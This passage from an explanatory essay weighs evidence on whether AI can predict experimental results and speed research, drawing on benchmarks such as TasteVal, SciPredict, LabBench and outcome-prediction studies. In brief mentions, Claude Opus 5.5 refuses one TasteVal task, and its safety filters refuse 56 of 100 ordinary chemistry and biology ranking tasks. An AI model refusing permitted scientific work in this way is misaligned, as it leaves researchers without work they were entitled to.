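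### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a general argument of this kind in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposes asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. The limits he lists include the speed of the physical world, missing data, and chaotic systems, in which small errors grow so quickly that even an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only a little.

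Amodei guesses that AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that they could fit 100 years into one, because researchers have to repeat experiments some "irreducible" number of times to learn what they can't deduce. In a footnote he adds that AI may also choose experiments better, for example by learning more from the first round and narrowing the second to the key questions. This would reduce the number of rounds but not eliminate the need for them.

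One of Amodei's examples suggests that waiting for experiments is not always what delays a discovery. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Better thinkers might have seen this sooner. Amodei also notes that the same few people often make several of biology's major discoveries, which suggests that these discoveries depend partly on skill, not only on a long random search.

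A reader commenting on a forum copy of *Machines of Loving Grace* objected that nobody can be confident that most of these bottlenecks are unavoidable. Amodei partly agrees, because he expects intelligence to find ways round many of them eventually, for instance by developing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals. He therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares largely about how soon this will happen, and his figures are guesses.

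### Research taste

AI forecasters call skill at choosing experiments and learning from them "research taste". *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, describes it as basically how fast someone learns from experiments. Davidson cites a six-fold gain for a company whose researchers all matched its best one. That figure apparently comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. When the friends counted only taste, not engineering skill, their median answer was a 3.25-fold gain.

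Kokotajlo and Lifland answer the argument from Amdahl's law by appealing to research taste, or skill at choosing experiments. They imagine an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but poor at carrying them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time and gets no faster, the law limits the speed-up to a factor of two only as long as researchers keep doing the same experiments. If the AI chooses experiments that are five times as valuable, progress is five times as fast, even if each one takes the same time as before.

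This is a good answer as long as such experiments exist. In the example at the start of this section, the gain can't exceed a factor of ten, because one idea in ten already works. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that AI could eventually choose experiments at least 1,000 times better than the best people do. For that to be true, either the best researchers now waste 999 of every 1,000 hours of experiments, or there are experiments far more valuable than any they consider. The forecasters argue that skill doesn't seem to level off among the best people, and that the range above them may be about as large as the range below. They call this reasoning "highly speculative". But one researcher Forethought interviewed believed that perfect choices would hardly beat those of competent researchers.

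### TasteVal

In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn published the first direct measurement of this skill against human experts. Their benchmark, TasteVal, tests how well a researcher designs experiments and draws conclusions from them. It supplies the problem, so it does not measure one part of taste, the choice of which problems to work on.

To keep programming skill out of the score, they divide the work between two AI agents. The model being tested is the Researcher, which describes experiments in words and may not write or run any code for them. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out each experiment and reports the results without interpreting them or suggesting what to try next. Human experts direct the same Coder, which is not told whether it is working for a person or a model. Separate AI monitors check messages in both directions.

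Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published a task they had decided not to use. In it, the Researcher chooses 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The Coder then trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss across the languages.

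Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU, or after 120 hours in total. The Researcher can run only one experiment at a time, but it can think for as long as it likes within the 120 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best human attempt on each as the baseline. Each model made six attempts per task.

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much computing two researchers need to reach the same score. Suppose that on one task a model takes 10 hours to reach the expert's final score, which took the expert 40. The model's multiplier is 40/10, or 4. On a second task, the model finishes after 40 hours with a score that the expert reached in 10, so its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. TasteVal combines the two with a geometric mean, the square root of 4 × 0.25, which is 1. The two results are the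 reverse of each other, so they should cancel out. An ordinary average would be about 2.1, which would make the model look much better than the expert.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This means it needed about 17 hours of computing (9 to 35 hours across the interval) to get as far as the expert did in 40. Each attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The interval is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and models do far better on some than on others. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the tasks, but its multiplier is almost the same if everyone is scored on the other seven.

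If the same multiplier applied to the hypothetical ten-month project in the first section, which included six months of waiting, an infinitely fast thinker would finish in 2.6 months instead of six. The multiplier would also raise the economists' ceiling on progress in proportion, because it acts like an increase in K in their formula, whereas thinking faster adds to L. With Epoch AI's value for ρ, the ceiling would go from 5.7 to about 13. There would still be a ceiling, because even a researcher with excellent taste has to run some experiments.

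Multipliers have also risen quickly, doubling about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every 3 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). Jaffe and Sherburn trust this trend more than the figure for any one model.

Final scores have improved much more slowly. Opus 5.5 improved on a deliberately weak starting solution by only 14% more than the expert did, and this measure has doubled every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration. The two trends are compatible because progress on a task usually slows as the score rises. If the expert spends the last 20 hours on a small gain, a slightly better researcher can match the expert's final score in half the time. So the 3-month doubling is evidence that models now reach expert-level results with much less waiting, but not that their results are far better.

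### How much of this is prediction

A high multiplier need not come from good predictions. A researcher can also save time by knowing which published methods work, stopping bad runs early, or interpreting results correctly. Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI model search the literature and label how original 540 of the models' final entries were. "Tuned" solutions followed an existing recipe, "composed" ones combined published methods, and "modified" ones changed a method substantially. An "invented" solution had to include a component absent from the literature. None of the 540 did, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful attempts.

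The experts did not invent anything either. Of their final entries, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The result therefore doesn't show that models are less original than people, who also had only 40 hours of computing. It suggests that high scores came mostly from choosing and combining known methods. Past results are a better guide to known methods than to new ones, so the multiplier may be lower for research that depends on new ideas.

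An experiment by Jaffe and Sherburn comes closer to testing prediction. They made a version of Claude Opus 5.0 that had to write 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle during an experiment, unless the experiment finished first, so it did its extra thinking while it would otherwise have been waiting. Without being told to, it often wrote down numeric predictions before seeing results, and it listed the conditions under which it would stop a run. It also read more widely. It used computing 1.38 times as efficiently as the ordinary version but cost 53% more.

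The interval for that gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. Even if there was a real gain, it could have come from the wider reading or the stopping rules. Jaffe and Sherburn also directly tested how well models predict experiment scores, and even the best predictions had considerable errors.

The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The strongest human attempts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which had the second-highest multiplier of the models in their standard setup, rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. This supports checking important results, because a researcher who can't tell luck from improvement will also learn the wrong lessons about what to predict next.

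### Judging proposals

TasteVal gives a researcher feedback after every experiment, but people often have to choose between projects before they have any results. Anthropic tested this kind of judgement in TASTE, a benchmark published in August 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote AI safety research proposals, and researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs on which the researchers largely agreed, and a model has to pick the better proposal in each pair. Human experts match the preferred answer about 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best model, Fable 5.

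Guessing would give 50% on average, but with only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by ten percentage points either way, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, and found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

Nobody carried out the proposals, so these scores measure agreement with experts, not whether the projects would have succeeded. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. The models could have better judgement, but the low scores are not evidence of that. They are a reason to doubt that skill at choosing projects is improving as fast as the skill that TasteVal measures.

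### From benchmarks to forecasts

That doubt matters for forecasts of AI progress. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will reach superintelligence, meaning it is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model calculates a company's research effort by multiplying its research taste by the number of experiments it can run. Doubling taste therefore has the same effect as doubling the number of experiments, and TasteVal defines its multiplier in the same way.

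Early TasteVal results influenced the model's settings in August 2026. In that month's revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves. He also raised his estimate of how far the best researchers exceed the median, from 3.7 to 4 times. Kokotajlo left his estimates unchanged because they were already about as high. All three forecasters had supported TasteVal's design.

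They also discovered that until shortly before the update, the model had ignored the time needed to retrain AI systems with each new algorithm. Halstead suspected there were other such delays, so he gave a 25% chance that unknown serial steps would make the last stage, from automated coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, take at least six months. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, this mostly affects the fastest scenarios, where thinking has sped up most.

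Jaffe and Sherburn calculated that their full results would imply that the compute multiplier doubles every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score for general AI capability, compared with about 8 points in Kokotajlo's settings. With the faster rate, the chance that improvements in taste alone would make AI research accelerate with each doubling rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

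They call these naive extrapolations, not forecasts, because they depend on several assumptions. The recent trend has to continue. Taste has to improve as fast in research at leading AI companies as it does on TasteVal, even though those companies run many large experiments at once and TasteVal runs small ones in sequence on a single GPU. The parts of taste that TasteVal leaves out, such as choosing problems, also have to improve at the same rate, and the TASTE results give some reason to doubt that they will.

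Companies' research also rarely has a score as clear as TasteVal's. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. Neither drop was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, TasteVal overstates how good models are at messier research, but not necessarily how fast they are improving.

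The AI Futures Project's latest forecast relies more on evidence from inside a company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI sped up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. They now all expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives a date of July or September 2027.

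A 1.7-fold speed-up at a company that still has to run its experiments is good evidence that waiting for results has not stopped AI from accelerating research. But the figure combines the effects of faster coding, better choices of experiments and everything else AI does there, so it doesn't isolate the gain from predicting results.

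## Predictions of results in the natural and social sciences

Scientists who work with living cells or human participants have even more reason to want good predictions, because a faster computer won't make cells grow sooner. AI has also lengthened the queue of experiments waiting to be run. Researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT surveyed 637 scientists. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages such as physical experiments, and 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey recruited through online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users.

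### How well people forecast

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts to forecast how hard people would work under 15 different incentives when the task was to press two keys in turn for ten minutes. The average of the experts' forecasts came close to the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Averaging helps because individual errors partly cancel. Senior and highly cited experts did no better than other experts, and experts were no better than non-experts at ranking the incentives by effectiveness.

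The Social Science Prediction Platform collects forecasts of study results before the results are known. In *Forecasting Social Science* (2025), DellaVigna and Vivalt examined the platform's first 100 projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was fairly accurate but overestimated the effects, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

People can also predict which published findings will hold up. In a prediction market on replications, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a repeat of the study succeeds, and the price serves as an estimate of the chance of success. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon et al., 2021) pooled 103 replications and found that the markets favoured the right outcome in 73% of them. Markets this accurate can help in deciding which studies to repeat, but a journal that relied on them instead of repeating the studies would have been wrong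 about more than a quarter of the findings.

Technology companies have a longer record, because they test changes to their websites by showing the old and new versions to randomly chosen users (an A/B test). *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) reports that about a third of tested ideas at Microsoft helped, a third made no difference and a third did harm. At Google and Bing, only 10–20% helped. The staff may still have forecast well, because tests are inexpensive enough to justify trying ideas that will probably fail, and earlier teams had already made the obvious improvements. A change to the way Bing displayed advertising headlines is stronger evidence of bad forecasting. Managers gave it low priority, and it waited more than six months before an engineer tested it and found that it raised revenue by 12%.

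### Simulated survey participants

Language models can predict the result of a social science experiment by simulating the participants. A researcher describes a person to the model, shows it the material given to one group in the experiment, and records its answer. The researcher repeats this for many simulated people in each group. The difference between the groups' average answers is the predicted effect.

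*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), a working paper, reports using GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85. The version published in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It describes GPT-4 as about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts, which are usually more accurate than individual ones.

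However, a model's training data may contain the results it is asked to predict, so the model could reproduce them without predicting anything. This problem, called contamination, is hard to rule out because a result can appear in a preprint, a talk or a news story long before a journal publishes it. Ashokkumar and colleagues therefore separately analyzed studies that nobody had published or posted by the cutoff date of GPT-4's training data. The correlations remained high, so contamination does not explain them.

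GPT-4 also consistently overestimated the size of the effects, which correlation, like R², doesn't show. Suppose four messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and a model predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8. The correlation is perfect, so a campaign can use the predictions to pick the best message. But if a message must gain at least 3 points to be worth its cost, the campaign would wrongly approve the second one. Halving every prediction would fix this, but the campaign would need real experiments to learn that it should divide by 2, and the right divisor might be different for the next topic. One likely reason for the overestimates is that simulated people attend to every word of a message, while real people skim it or have already made up their minds.

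A correlation across 70 different experiments may also overstate how well the model can choose between options in any one of them. Some topics produce large effects and others hardly any, so a model can score well just by telling those topics apart. Researchers who want to skip an experiment usually need to choose between options within it. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested the model on 15 megastudies, which each try many interventions side by side, with 606 effects in all. The correlations were lower than for the 70 experiments, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

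Simulation can still shorten an experiment without replacing it. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) consider simulated participants an unreliable substitute for real ones and study ways to combine the two. In the simplest version, a researcher surveys 100 people and simulates the same people's answers. The average gap between the real and simulated answers measures the model's bias. The researcher then simulates thousands more people and corrects their average by that gap. The corrected estimate is unbiased even if the simulations are bad, and good simulations make it more precise. If real and simulated answers correlate at 0.5 across people, the researcher needs at best a quarter fewer real people (0.5² = 0.25) for the same precision.

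### Biology, chemistry and physics

The first prominent result in the natural sciences was BrainBench, introduced in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo et al., 2024). Luo and colleagues gave models and neuroscientists two versions of a paper's abstract, one altered to report a different result, and asked which was real. The models averaged 81% and the neuroscientists 63%, and both were right more often when they were more confident. Luo and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none. But recognising the real result is easier than predicting it, because an altered abstract may be slightly inconsistent.

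Newer tests describe only the experiment. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) has 405 questions about physics, biology and chemistry experiments, based on papers published after March 2025 to keep the results out of the models' training data. Some questions are multiple choice, and others require a number within an accepted range or a written answer that meets an expert's criteria. The 15 models scored between 14% and 26%, and a separate group of experts scored about 20%. If some results did leak into the training data, the models' true ability is even lower. The best of these models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are now well behind the newest ones.

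The models and the experts were about equally accurate, but only the experts could tell which results they were likely to predict correctly. Sehwag and colleagues asked both groups to rate how predictable each result was without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on the results they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of their rating. Researchers could therefore use experts' predictions to skip a few experiments, though about one in five of those predictions would be wrong. The models' predictions were too inaccurate at every rating to replace any experiment safely.

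In the most demanding test so far, *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), AI agents ranked the experiments in a study by their measured outcome, for example by putting 13 versions of a chemical reaction in order of yield. Each agent had up to eight hours, a GPU and web access. The 100 public tasks come from papers in Nature Portfolio journals. Since agents might find those papers online, the tasks hide which study they came from, and agents must stop if they come across the results. Another 16 tasks use unpublished laboratory results.

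Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, a rank correlation of 0.478, but its safety filters made it refuse 56 of the 100 public tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.431 on all 100, and letting it work almost five times as long did not help. By the bell-curve rule from the first section, picking the top candidate from a ranking this good would capture roughly half of the best candidate's advantage over the average. Such a ranking is well worth having when a laboratory can test only a few candidates, but it is far too inaccurate to replace the measurements. In a typical run, the agent put only 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

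These scores may understate how predictable ordinary experiments are. Tu and colleagues avoided comparisons with an obvious trend, such as rising concentrations of one ingredient, and chose most of the public tasks partly by how hard GPT-6 Astra found them. They did not select the unpublished tasks this way, but scores on those tasks were no better. Among the agents that completed at least nine of them, average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.41. Nearly all the agents beat random rankings, which is good evidence that they can predict results they have never seen. But random rankings are a weak baseline, and a chemist's rule of thumb might beat them too. The agents also submitted rankings without probabilities, so the scores don't measure whether they could identify which of their rankings were reliable.

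An agent's accuracy in predicting one property of a material can be a poor guide to its accuracy on another, as two of the unpublished tasks show. Both concern the same kind of battery electrolyte, one salt dissolved in a series of solvents. All thirteen agents ranked the solutions almost perfectly by how well they conduct electricity, scoring between 0.89 and 0.95. When they ranked them by electrochemical window, the range of voltages that a solution withstands before it breaks down, scores ran from −0.55 to 0.07, so some rankings were closer to reversed than to correct. Conductivity depends largely on properties that chemists have tabulated, such as the solvent's viscosity, while breakdown depends more on what happens at the surface of the electrode and on how the laboratory defines its onset.

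Averaging predictions may help less for AI than it did for DellaVigna and Pope's experts, because it cancels errors only when forecasters make different ones. The agents' rankings agreed with one another much more than with the measurements (0.52 versus 0.33), because the agents relied on the same simple rules about what increases what.

### Choosing the next laboratory experiment

A scientist who can't predict a result may still be able to choose a test that settles the question quickly. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests this with 20 tasks from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. An agent receives everything the laboratory knew at a given point and has to decide what to do next. The grader checks its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%.

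The agents were much better at interpreting past experiments than at choosing new ones. On average, they met 47% of the criteria that required saying what something was, but only 21% of those that required choosing or ranking. None of the five agents met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

One task concerned a compound that kills cells and strongly activates a signalling pathway called NF-κB, but no experiment in the records tested whether the pathway caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to test this but ranked it second. Reilly and colleagues reran the task with one added sentence: "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20. Similar hints changed its decision on all four other tasks where they were tried. Reilly and colleagues take this as proof that the models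 already have the knowledge.

That is true of the biology, but the hint also supplied the judgement that the task was meant to test, and whoever wrote it knew the answer. The low scores also call for some caution, because Reilly and colleagues work for Gamow Labs, which sells data of this kind, and they made tasks harder when an AI solved them too easily. The laboratory's decision may not have been the best one, and another team of biologists with the same records might have chosen differently. Contamination is less of a worry, since the records were private.

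### A reaction that nobody knew would fail

In October 2026 Google and the Polish-founded chemistry company Molecule.one had an AI system look for a new chemical reaction. The system combined Google's Gemini 4 Argon with Molecule.one's Maria, which plans experiments and runs them in an automated laboratory. Within three days it proposed a way to join two common building blocks of drugs by removing a single nitrogen atom from a molecule, with every step in one vessel. The fullest account is Sizov (2026), *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті*, a Ukrainian version of a report by TechCrunch.

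On 12 October Maria planned 384 experiments in half an hour, and human chemists adjusted the plan. The laboratory ran them two days later, and Maria took another six days to analyse the results. The nitrogen had not moved. Human chemists then discovered that two starting ingredients used in almost all of the experiments were incompatible. According to the team, neither the people nor the AI had noticed this beforehand.

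A correct prediction would have saved about eight days of a 31-day project. A small trial of the two ingredients together might have done the same, which suggests that the plan's size was falsely reassuring, because running hundreds of experiments in parallel does little to protect against a mistake they all share.

But one of the 384 did not contain the troublesome ingredient, and it worked. The chemists did some of their own experiments and had the system plan a second round with that ingredient replaced. This time 37 of 96 attempts succeeded, and in a final run with all the steps in one vessel, six of seven did. If the team had run only the combinations it expected to work best, it might not have had the first-round success to build on.

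Molecule.one has good reason to think that its system predicts chemistry well. A headline on the company's website, *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, claims that Maria predicts reaction outcomes "up to 3× more accurately" than GPT-6 Astra. The post is dated 19 October, five days after the failed experiments. The claim is compatible with those failures, because a system can be more accurate than its rivals on familiar reactions and still miss an interaction that makes an untried reaction fail.

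Four months earlier, an OpenAI model working with the same laboratory had proposed using an additive called TEMPO in a reaction used to make drugs, and the average yield rose. OpenAI's *AI chemist improves reaction* nevertheless reports 10,080 test reactions, because an additive can look promising with one pair of starting materials and fail with most others. A chemist who knew in advance that TEMPO would help on average still would not have known which pairs it helps.

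### What it would take to replace an experiment

Results are easiest to predict when they depend on a few well-understood properties that differ a lot between the options, as with conductivity. It also helps to have records of many similar experiments measured in the same way, including the failures that journals seldom publish. Molecule.one ran over 200,000 small reactions in twelve months, partly because nothing comparable had been published. Prediction is harder when the experiment is designed to be new, when one overlooked interaction can ruin it, or when earlier work has already made the obvious improvements, as at Google and Bing. Machine learning results are easier to predict in that records are easy to collect and scores are numerical, but many of the field's ideas are new by design.

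A convincing test would use experiments that a laboratory was already about to run, rather than ones chosen because they were hard or had been published. The model would record a probability for every possible result before the experiments were run, so the results could not be in its training data. The test would compare its forecasts with the pooled forecasts of people in the field and with a simple rule, such as assuming that each experiment will turn out like the most similar past one. The laboratory would also write down in advance what it would do after each result, because an error matters little if it changes no decision.

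If the model did well, the laboratory could start skipping the experiments whose results it predicted most confidently, except for a random sample run as a check. If the laboratory tolerates wrong predictions for 5% of these experiments, it needs 59 random checks that all agree with the model to be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 5%. A model that was wrong 5% of the time would pass all 59 with a probability of only about 0.048 (0.95⁵⁹). If one check fails, the laboratory needs 93 checks in total. The result applies only to experiments like those sampled, so a laboratory that had checked predictions of conductivity would need a new set of checks for the electrochemical window.

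## Predictions of machine learning results from a description

In some machine learning studies, a forecaster reads a description of a proposed experiment, sometimes with its code, and predicts the result without seeing any part of the run. Because the forecaster has no early results that might correct a bad guess, these studies are the most relevant to whether a researcher could skip an experiment.

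### Choosing the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used language models to predict which of two methods would win on more benchmarks. A pair might be two ways of jailbreaking a language model (getting it to answer requests it normally refuses). Both methods in a pair came from the same conference paper, because results from different papers may not be comparable. An AI model summarised each method without its results, and students checked the 1,585 test pairs against the papers. At least one method in each of these pairs appeared after 1 June 2024, when the training data of GPT-4.1, the model they built on, ends.

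Wen and colleagues' system combines a search tool for earlier papers with a version of GPT-4.1 that they trained further on 6,000 older pairs of methods. It chose the better method in 77% of the test pairs. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 51%, and other leading models of the time did little better. Wen and colleagues describe these scores as no better than random guessing.

The untrained models may have had some ability to predict results that their scores understate, because the scoring was strict. Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so Wen and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders and marked the answer wrong if the choice changed. A model that guesses at random each time is right in both orders on only 25% of pairs, and one that always picks the first idea scores zero. Guessing yields 50% only if the model keeps the same guess in both orders.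 If a model scored 51% but changed its answer on a fifth of the pairs, it was right on about 64% of the rest.

Wen and colleagues also gave 45 of the pairs, which they call a challenging subset, to 25 expert researchers, five for each of five topics. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%).

With so few pairs, luck can shift the scores considerably. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the system this is √(0.644 × 0.356/45), or about 7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 50% to 78%. The experts' interval runs from 34% to 64%. If the two were equally good and made unrelated mistakes, a gap this large would occur about 13% of the time. The evidence that the system beats experts is suggestive at best, although the experts had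 the easier rule, since they answered each pair only once and could expect 50% from guessing.

The best expert on each topic did better than the majority vote, and together these experts got 27 pairs right (60.0%). But Wen and colleagues chose them by their scores on the same pairs, which makes them look better than they are. With about nine pairs per topic, the best of five people flipping coins would get 69% right on average. The experts also agreed with their group's majority vote 75% of the time, but five people flipping coins would agree with theirs 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards the majority. So there is little sign that the experts knew anything useful about these pairs. They might have done better if they had been given more than nine minutes and a summary. Most researchers would want far more than that before committing weeks to an idea.

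A system trained on published papers might also learn shortcuts. Papers usually report that the new method wins, so a system could do well by spotting which idea is newer. Wen and colleagues removed the dates and found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. They then had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as preferring the more specialised idea. On average, the system was right 81% of the time when the shortcut pointed to the winner and 69% when it didn't, so it seems to use such shortcuts but doesn't depend on them.

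Laboratories want to know about failed ideas, but published papers leave out most of them. Wen and colleagues therefore tested the system on 33 unpublished ideas for better ways of prompting language models, each paired with an existing method. People had proposed about half of the ideas and an AI the rest. The system correctly predicted which method would do better in 21 pairs (63.6%, with a 95% interval from about 47% to 80%). If most of the new ideas did worse than the existing methods, always choosing the existing method might have scored as well. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea, so a reliable predictor would be valuable here.

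### A follow-up with leaderboards

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) asked about one benchmark at a time. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards for language-processing methods and trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on most of them. It scored 77.1% on the 869 test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which they did not train. They also counted an answer as wrong if it changed when the order of the pair changed, and they state that guessing would score 25%.

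Large differences between methods should be easier to predict than small ones, and for the trained model they were. It was right on 71% of pairs whose scores were about one standard deviation apart, and on about 85% of pairs that were two or three apart. GPT-5's accuracy was 62% at one standard deviation, 61% at two and 56% at three. Only 91 pairs had the widest gap, so the decline may be due to chance, but there is no sign that larger differences were easier for GPT-5 to predict.

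The 77.1% probably overstates how well the trained model would predict new work. The test ideas date from the same years as the training ideas and come from many of the same leaderboards, so the model could learn what tends to win on each one. Mule and colleagues also tested it on 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, using papers from 2024 onwards. It scored 46%, the same as GPT-5, and the best of the other versions they trained scored 49%. These scores are well above 25%, but a guesser who never changed an answer would do about as well. On a set of pairs supplied by Wen and colleagues, Mule and colleagues' best version scored 67%, about ten points below the system Wen's group had trained for the purpose.

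### Predicting the size of an improvement

Bansal and colleagues asked for a prediction of the score itself, because a researcher who knows only which of two ideas is better can't tell whether either is worth running. Their 269 ideas were changes to programs for eight small data-science competitions, such as classifying toxic comments and predicting taxi fares. The forecaster saw the task, the program and its current score, the idea, and the exact edit to the code. To make changes in score comparable across tasks, Bansal and colleagues divided each one by the standard deviation of all the changes on that task.

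Three AI models proposed the ideas. Half of the time, their instructions were to suggest a change that would make the score worse but that a competent researcher might propose in good faith. Many ideas did not work as intended. Based on the rates that Bansal and colleagues give, predicting the direction of the score change from the proposer's intention alone would have been right roughly 74% of the time. Without knowing the intention, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 82% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 76%.

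Proposing a change with a known effect may be easier than judging someone else's, because a proposer can avoid changes whose effect is doubtful. When Fable 5.1 was trying to improve the score, its ideas did so 88% of the time, but when it predicted the effects of all the ideas, it got the direction right for only 78% of them.

The estimate that Opus 5.5's favourite idea yields about 70% of the best idea's gain assumes that predictions and outcomes follow a bell curve with a correlation r of √0.49, or 0.7. An idea whose prediction is one standard deviation above average then turns out, on average, r standard deviations above average. Among ten ideas, the highest prediction is typically about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so that idea's outcome should be about 0.7 × 1.54, or 1.08, standard deviations above the mean. The best idea's outcome is typically about 1.54 standard deviations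 above the mean, which gives a ratio of 0.7, and this ratio is the same for any number of ideas.

Real outcomes don't follow a bell curve. Most of the ideas barely changed the score and a few changed it a lot, so the gain depends heavily on whether the forecaster recognises those few. The ideas that were meant to fail probably also help the forecaster, because they widen the range of outcomes, while a research agent normally chooses among ideas that it expects to work. If leaving them out halved the spread of the predictions but left the size of the errors unchanged, R² would fall to 0.1225/(0.1225 + 0.51), or 0.19, and the idea predicted to be best would yield only 44% of the gain from the actual best. These figures are invented, but they show why 70% may be too high for ordinary research.

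Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds, which correspond to 97% and 62% of the best idea's gain. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. Each task had only about 34 ideas, so a few large effects can strongly affect its R². In a competition to predict which requests for free pizza succeeded, one such effect came from telling the program whether the data named the person who gave the pizza. This improved the score by 2.75 standard deviations, and Opus 5.5 predicted 2.96. One could predict this gain by reasoning, since a named giver suggests that the request succeeded. On dog breeds, penalising large weights more heavily at the start of training improved the score by 1.00 standard deviations, but Opus 5.5 predicted a drop of 1.29. The model that proposed the idea had also predicted that it would lower the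 score.

Opus 5.5 has a slope of 0.61, so for an idea that gains 2 standard deviations, it predicts a gain of about 1.2 on average. A researcher who ran only the ideas with predictions above 1.5 would therefore miss many of the best ones.

Predicting from a description makes sense only if the description largely determines the result. In a separate check on three tasks, Bansal and colleagues had two models carry out the same 66 ideas. For 58 of the ideas, the two results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. In most of the other eight cases, the idea was open-ended or one model's run failed.

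### Predicting the next score in a project

Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from attempts by people and AI models at four TasteVal tasks. The forecaster predicted each experiment's score from the task, the experiment's description, and the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in the same attempt. This is closer to real research than predicting the result of an isolated idea, because a researcher in the middle of a project already has some results.

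Jaffe and Sherburn divide each prediction's miss by the average change in score between consecutive earlier experiments in the same attempt. Suppose the earlier experiments had losses of 3.50, 3.40 and 3.44. The loss changed by 0.10 and then by 0.04, an average of 0.07. If the forecaster predicts 3.39 and the result is 3.42, the miss is 0.03 and the scaled error is 0.03/0.07, or 0.43. They cap each scaled error at 2 so that a few very inaccurate predictions don't dominate the average.

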